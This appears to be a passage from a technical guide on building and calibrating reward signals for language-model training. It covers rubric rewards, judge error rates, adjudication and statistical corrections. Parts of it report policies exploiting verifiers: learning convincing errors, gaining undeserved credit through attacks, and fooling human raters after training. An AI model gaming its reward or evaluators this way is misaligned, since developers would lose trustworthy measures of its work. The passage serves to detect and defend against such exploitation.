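*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a method developed at Huawei for models that answer questions about images, and its machine-readable format for criteria. Each criterion has a description, a type (essential or additional), a weight, a reference and a tag. The tag names the program that can check the criterion, and is empty if a language model has to judge it.

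For the medical summary, a criterion might require the draft to state the reduction in stroke risk. A language model copies the figure out of the draft, say "12.0%", and a program compares it with the stored 12%. The language model has no access to the stored value, so it can't copy that instead. For a criterion without a fixed answer, such as whether the draft explains why a trial ended early, a judge model compares the draft with a reference text and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. In the original setting, neither model has access to the image, because a model that did might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

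RLR³ also requires that a program check only values taken from the response. This rules out a shortcut that resembles the engineer's export. A developer could ask a language model whether a draft "correctly describes the side effects", store true or false, and have a program confirm that the value is true. The criterion would look checkable, but the program would only be reading back the model's judgement.

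In a weighted sum, points for minor criteria can offset a serious failure. Suppose the correct risk reduction is essential and worth 3 points, and two additional details are worth 2 points and 1 point. A draft with the wrong figure and both details gets 3 points, the same as a draft with only the right figure. RLR³ sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, so the draft with the wrong figure gets zero.

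This rule can be too harsh when combined with another step that spreads out close scores within a group. Suppose every response copies two essential passages almost perfectly, with similarity scores between 0.95 and 0.99, all above the pass threshold. Spreading the scores turns 0.95 into 0.5, so a response that scored 0.95 on both passages counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and gets zero.

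In three comparisons, training with RLR³ beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks for each method, so both methods' scores are probably somewhat too high.

An audit gives better evidence about the individual parts. The researchers constructed 1,000 faulty responses and measured how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit. The table omits irrelevant responses, which rarely got credit in any setting.

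| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit: deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Scoring model sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No limits on what it sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

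Accuracy on ordinary responses barely differed between the settings, so a developer who tested only ordinary responses would have seen no reason to hide anything from the scoring model. The settings differed by a few points on faulty responses, but training can reinforce such errors thousands of times. Program-checked criteria are also open to attack, because a language model still picks out the value that the program checks. With the full method, attacks earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the program-checked criteria and 13.7% of the judged ones.

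### Second ratings and adjudication

A second reviewer should rate a random sample of the recorded items without seeing the first reviewer's answers, which might influence her. A third person then settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication.

Suppose two reviewers each get 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 51 of 200 items and give the same wrong answer on another four or five. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will miss these shared errors, and there will be more of them if the reviewers have misconceptions in common. Giving the adjudicator some items on which the reviewers agreed, without telling her which ones they are, helps catch such errors.

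She first has to find out why the reviewers disagreed. If one of them overlooked a table, she can correct the label. If they understood the question differently, somebody has to rewrite the question and ask it again. If they hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did on reminders that the user is talking to an AI, the developer has to choose a standard or keep both answers.

Who may adjudicate a disagreement depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Designers can settle what their own policy means, but someone better informed should settle a question of fact. If a community's opinion is split, no one needs to adjudicate, and the record should show the share on each side. The record should always keep the original answers, because an adjudicated label on its own looks unanimous.

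The case for adjudication is based on this reasoning and on long practice in other fields, not on experiments that compare policies trained with and without adjudication.

### Duplicates and manipulated feedback

Repeated items give some answers extra weight, and they can make calibration look better than it is if the same summary appears in both the training data and the test set. Yu and colleagues removed 10,993 of the 103,484 examples in one of their three datasets as duplicates, but found none in another. Rubrics also contain repeated criteria. For RLR³, several models propose criteria, and another step keeps those that most of the models proposed and merges any that overlap. Where a trusted reference answer exists, the model that writes the rubric also checks that this answer meets every essential criterion, which catches some criteria that would penalise a correct response.

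Manipulated feedback is harder to remove, and Han and colleagues found that filtering did little to reduce the heart model's bias against proper refusals. Developers can also limit how much each account's ratings count and look for bursts of identical ratings. These precautions are sensible, but they won't catch a user who sincerely likes flattery. Deleting feedback only because it's unusual would also remove honest minority views.

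### Measuring a reviewer's error rates

Suppose a developer has 200 medical summaries with trusted reference labels, 80 bad and 120 good. A reviewer who doesn't know the labels accepts 12 of the bad ones and rejects 18 of the good ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 12 | 68 | 80 | 15% false positives | about 9–24% |
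| Good summaries | 102 | 18 | 120 | 15% false negatives | about 10–22% |

Youden's J is 0.70, with an interval of about 0.60 to 0.80, so her verdicts are clearly informative about summaries like these. If her errors are random, training on her verdicts should move the policy in the right direction, and the developer can use Cai and colleagues' reward correction.

The sample is too small to tell whether her real false positive rate is 10% or 20%, so a product that can tolerate 10% but not 20% needs a better estimate. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 200 bad summaries instead of 80.

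As with any verifier, the share of accepted summaries that are bad also depends on the proportion of summaries that are good. It is 11% in this test set (12 out of 114), but it would be 61% if only 10% of a policy's summaries were good.

Known error rates can correct an average as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

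$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - r_0}{1 - r_0 - r_1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of items that the reviewer or judge model accepts, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the false positive and false negative rates, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated share of good items. If our reviewer accepts 640 of 1,000 new summaries, the estimate is (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70, or 70%. Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from about 62% to 79%. About three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 200 reference labels, so having the reviewer read more new summaries would narrow the interval only slightly.

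Even with unlimited new summaries, an interval ten points wide would take about 400 reference labels, ideally 280 good and 120 bad. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough, but the corrected share in that example is zero, so the interval can't extend below it. Their method starts with a pilot of perhaps ten labels of each kind and uses the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between good and bad.

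### Where reference labels come from

The best reference is a procedure that others can repeat, such as recomputing each figure from the source table. For a question that takes judgement, the reference can come from specialists who have the full papers and more time than the reviewer, with an adjudicator to settle their disagreements. A developer can also plant errors, for example by changing 12% to 21% in a correct summary. The developer can then measure the false positive rate for the planted errors, but natural errors may be easier or harder to spot.

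A reference label can itself come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement figures for 54 code directories. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the comparison therefore measures agreement with that model, a weakness noted in the paper. The RLR³ audit has a similar limitation because language models produced its reference labels.

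Sometimes no reference labels exist. If the signal rates a summary's clarity, a developer can instead test whether it predicts the choices of patients who had no part in producing it. If specialists disagree about whether a finding is important, it is more accurate to report how often they agree than to report an error rate, which would imply a right answer. Part of the question may still be checkable, such as whether the summary mentions the finding at all. Without any reference, the field should be called "specialist's opinion", never "correct", and the signal is safer for ranking drafts than as a reward.

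### Correcting many model judgements with a few human ones

A judge model can score thousands of summaries for the price of a few expert reviews, but its average may be biased. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure that bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and proved that the resulting intervals are valid without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For an average, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this form:

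$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's average on the unlabelled items, $m$ is the number of items with human labels, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the human's answers on labelled item $j$.

Suppose there are 1,000 summaries, and a doctor labels a random sample of 100. The judge accepts 71 of these and the doctor accepts 61, so the judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high. The judge accepts 72% of the other 900, and subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

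How much the judge reduces the margin of error depends on how its errors are spread. If it accepted 12 summaries that the doctor rejected and rejected 2 that she accepted, the margin is 7.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the doctor's 100 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing a weight for the judge's contribution. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In this example, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the margin to 7.1 points.

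Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labelled items, $N$ is the total, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the human's scores. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.5, the 100 labels give about as much precision as 180 would without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and that it adds almost nothing below 0.2. A poor judge makes the method inefficient, but the method remains valid.

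The method requires the labelled items to be a random sample. If a doctor picks the odd-looking drafts, the result will measure the judge's bias on those drafts only. The predictions must also be independent of the labelled data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes on these 100 summaries therefore needs newly labelled summaries for the correction. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, and the accompanying software does not run with fewer than 15.

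The correction can matter even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, biased judges were most likely to produce a falsely "significant" difference when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. One reason may be that a judge with little random error can agree well with people despite slightly preferring long answers, and its consistency makes that preference look like a real finding. Unbiased judges didn't cause this problem. The simulations show that high agreement doesn't rule out a harmful bias, but they don't measure how often real judges are biased.

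If a judge matches all 30 human labels in a small sample, its true error rate could still be about 11%, but the correction would treat it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements in opposite directions for each system, and reporting that they were added.

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of an average score, so it can help show whether a policy has improved. It doesn't correct the scores of individual summaries, so it doesn't fix the reward used in training. Subtracting 10 points from every reward, for example, would leave the GRPO advantages unchanged, and a judge that gives long drafts higher scores would still do so.

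### Four ways to use a signal

A signal that is good enough for one purpose may be unsuitable for another.

| Use | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward | The developer has measured the error rates on the policy's own drafts, knows of no easy way to exploit the errors, and has an independent signal that can stop training | Share of required results that the draft reports with the correct figure |
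| Only to filter or rank | The signal separates better from worse among ordinary drafts, but may not withstand optimisation | Predicted thumbs-up, among drafts that pass the factual checks |
| Only for evaluation | The signal is accurate but too expensive for every draft, or the developer needs it as an independent check | A specialist's blind review of 100 random drafts |
| Not at all | Nobody knows what question the answers refer to, or they do no better than chance | An old "approved" field with no further information |

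No experiment has established exact thresholds for these decisions, and the harm a mistake would cause matters as much as the error rate. A 15% false positive rate may be acceptable when judging tone but far too high when checking drug doses.

Using a feedback score to rank responses is low-risk only if developers apply it a limited number of times, because repeatedly training a model on the top-ranked responses optimises it for that score. Meta's team for AI characters used predicted user reactions only to help choose among responses, hoping to limit the damage from a flawed score. Han and colleagues also trained their model by choosing the best of four responses and updating the model on it. After about 10,000 steps, the version with the highest weight on hearts had learned to say goodbye too often.

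A signal also stops being an independent check on a policy once the policy trains on it. Han and colleagues proposed using the heart model to help decide which releases to block, but if a release was trained on hearts, a high score may only show that the training worked.

### Measuring the errors again

Correcting a reviewer's ratings of the trained model with error rates measured before training can give the wrong result. Suppose half of the policy's summaries are good at first, and the reviewer, with the error rates measured above, accepts 50% of all summaries. During training, the policy learns to write convincing errors. The share of good summaries falls to 45%, and her false positive rate rises to 40%, while her false negative rate stays the same. She now accepts 60.25% of all summaries. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 65% good summaries, an apparent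 gain of 15 points, while the new rates give the correct share of 45%, a loss of 5 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When the judge's error rates on one model's answers were used to correct both models' scores, the biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. On mathematics, the error rates for the two models were more alike and the corrections worked better.

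Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail badly. A developer needs labels from both models to find out whether it holds. Because Fiedler compared two different models rather than one model before and after training, the results are only indirect evidence for re-measuring the judge's error rates after training.

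Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their raters accepted many more wrong programs after the models were trained with a reward based on two simple tests. In a further experiment that rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' accuracy rose and the raters' false positive rate increased much less. How much reviewers' error rates change therefore seems to depend on what the reward encourages.

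To re-measure error rates, a developer can sample new drafts from the current policy and get blind reference labels for some that the reviewer accepted and some that she rejected. Cai and colleagues' method of rechecking a tenth of the rejections keeps the estimated false negative rate up to date during training, but it can't detect the rise in the false positive rate that a policy exploiting the verifier would cause.

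### The signal that should stop a run

The signal used to decide whether to stop training should measure the property the developer wants and have no influence on the reward. For the medical summary, this could be a specialist's blind count of unsupported claims in new drafts. The signal should also cover qualities that the reward omits, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong rubric judge can reward longer answers that contain more errors.

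The rule should be fixed before training starts. For example, training could stop if the reward keeps rising while the specialist's score falls by more than its margin of error at two checks in a row. A smaller margin requires more labels. If 60% of drafts are good, 100 drafts per check give a margin of about 10 points for each score, and 400 give about 5, so a small decline would go unnoticed at first. Using the same prompts at each check usually makes the comparison more precise.

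A panel of judge models is faster but still has to make many judgements. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts every 25 steps. With three judges and about 30 criteria per medical prompt, each check takes roughly 27,000 judgements. Their judge-free measure, based on the policy's own probabilities, can serve as an early warning that triggers a human review. The developer needs a separate set of prompts to evaluate the final checkpoint, whichever signal selected it, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

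### What to pay for first

If checking one medical summary thoroughly takes half an hour, 200 reference labels take 100 hours of specialists' time. Blind second ratings double that, and adjudicating 51 disagreements at the same pace adds about 25 hours. Repeating everything twice during training would bring the total to around 675 hours. Few projects can get that much specialist time for every criterion, so it makes sense to focus on the criteria where an undetected error would do the most harm, such as doses and side effects.

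Complete records take little effort if reviewers fill them in while they work, and they can't be reconstructed later. Program checks also take little effort, and experiments support their use, but only for values that a program can check. The calibration formulas are mathematically proven, but the proofs hold only if the labels are correct and the sampling is random.

Calibration can also save money by ruling out a bad judge before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with their panel on 1,000 prompts in each field. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90–91% of criteria, close to the 92% of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited 37% of them.

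If the budget allows only one round of human labels after the initial calibration, it is best to collect them late in training, on both the policy's highest-scoring drafts and a random sample of its drafts. The highest-scoring drafts are the most likely to contain a new exploit, and the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common that exploit is.
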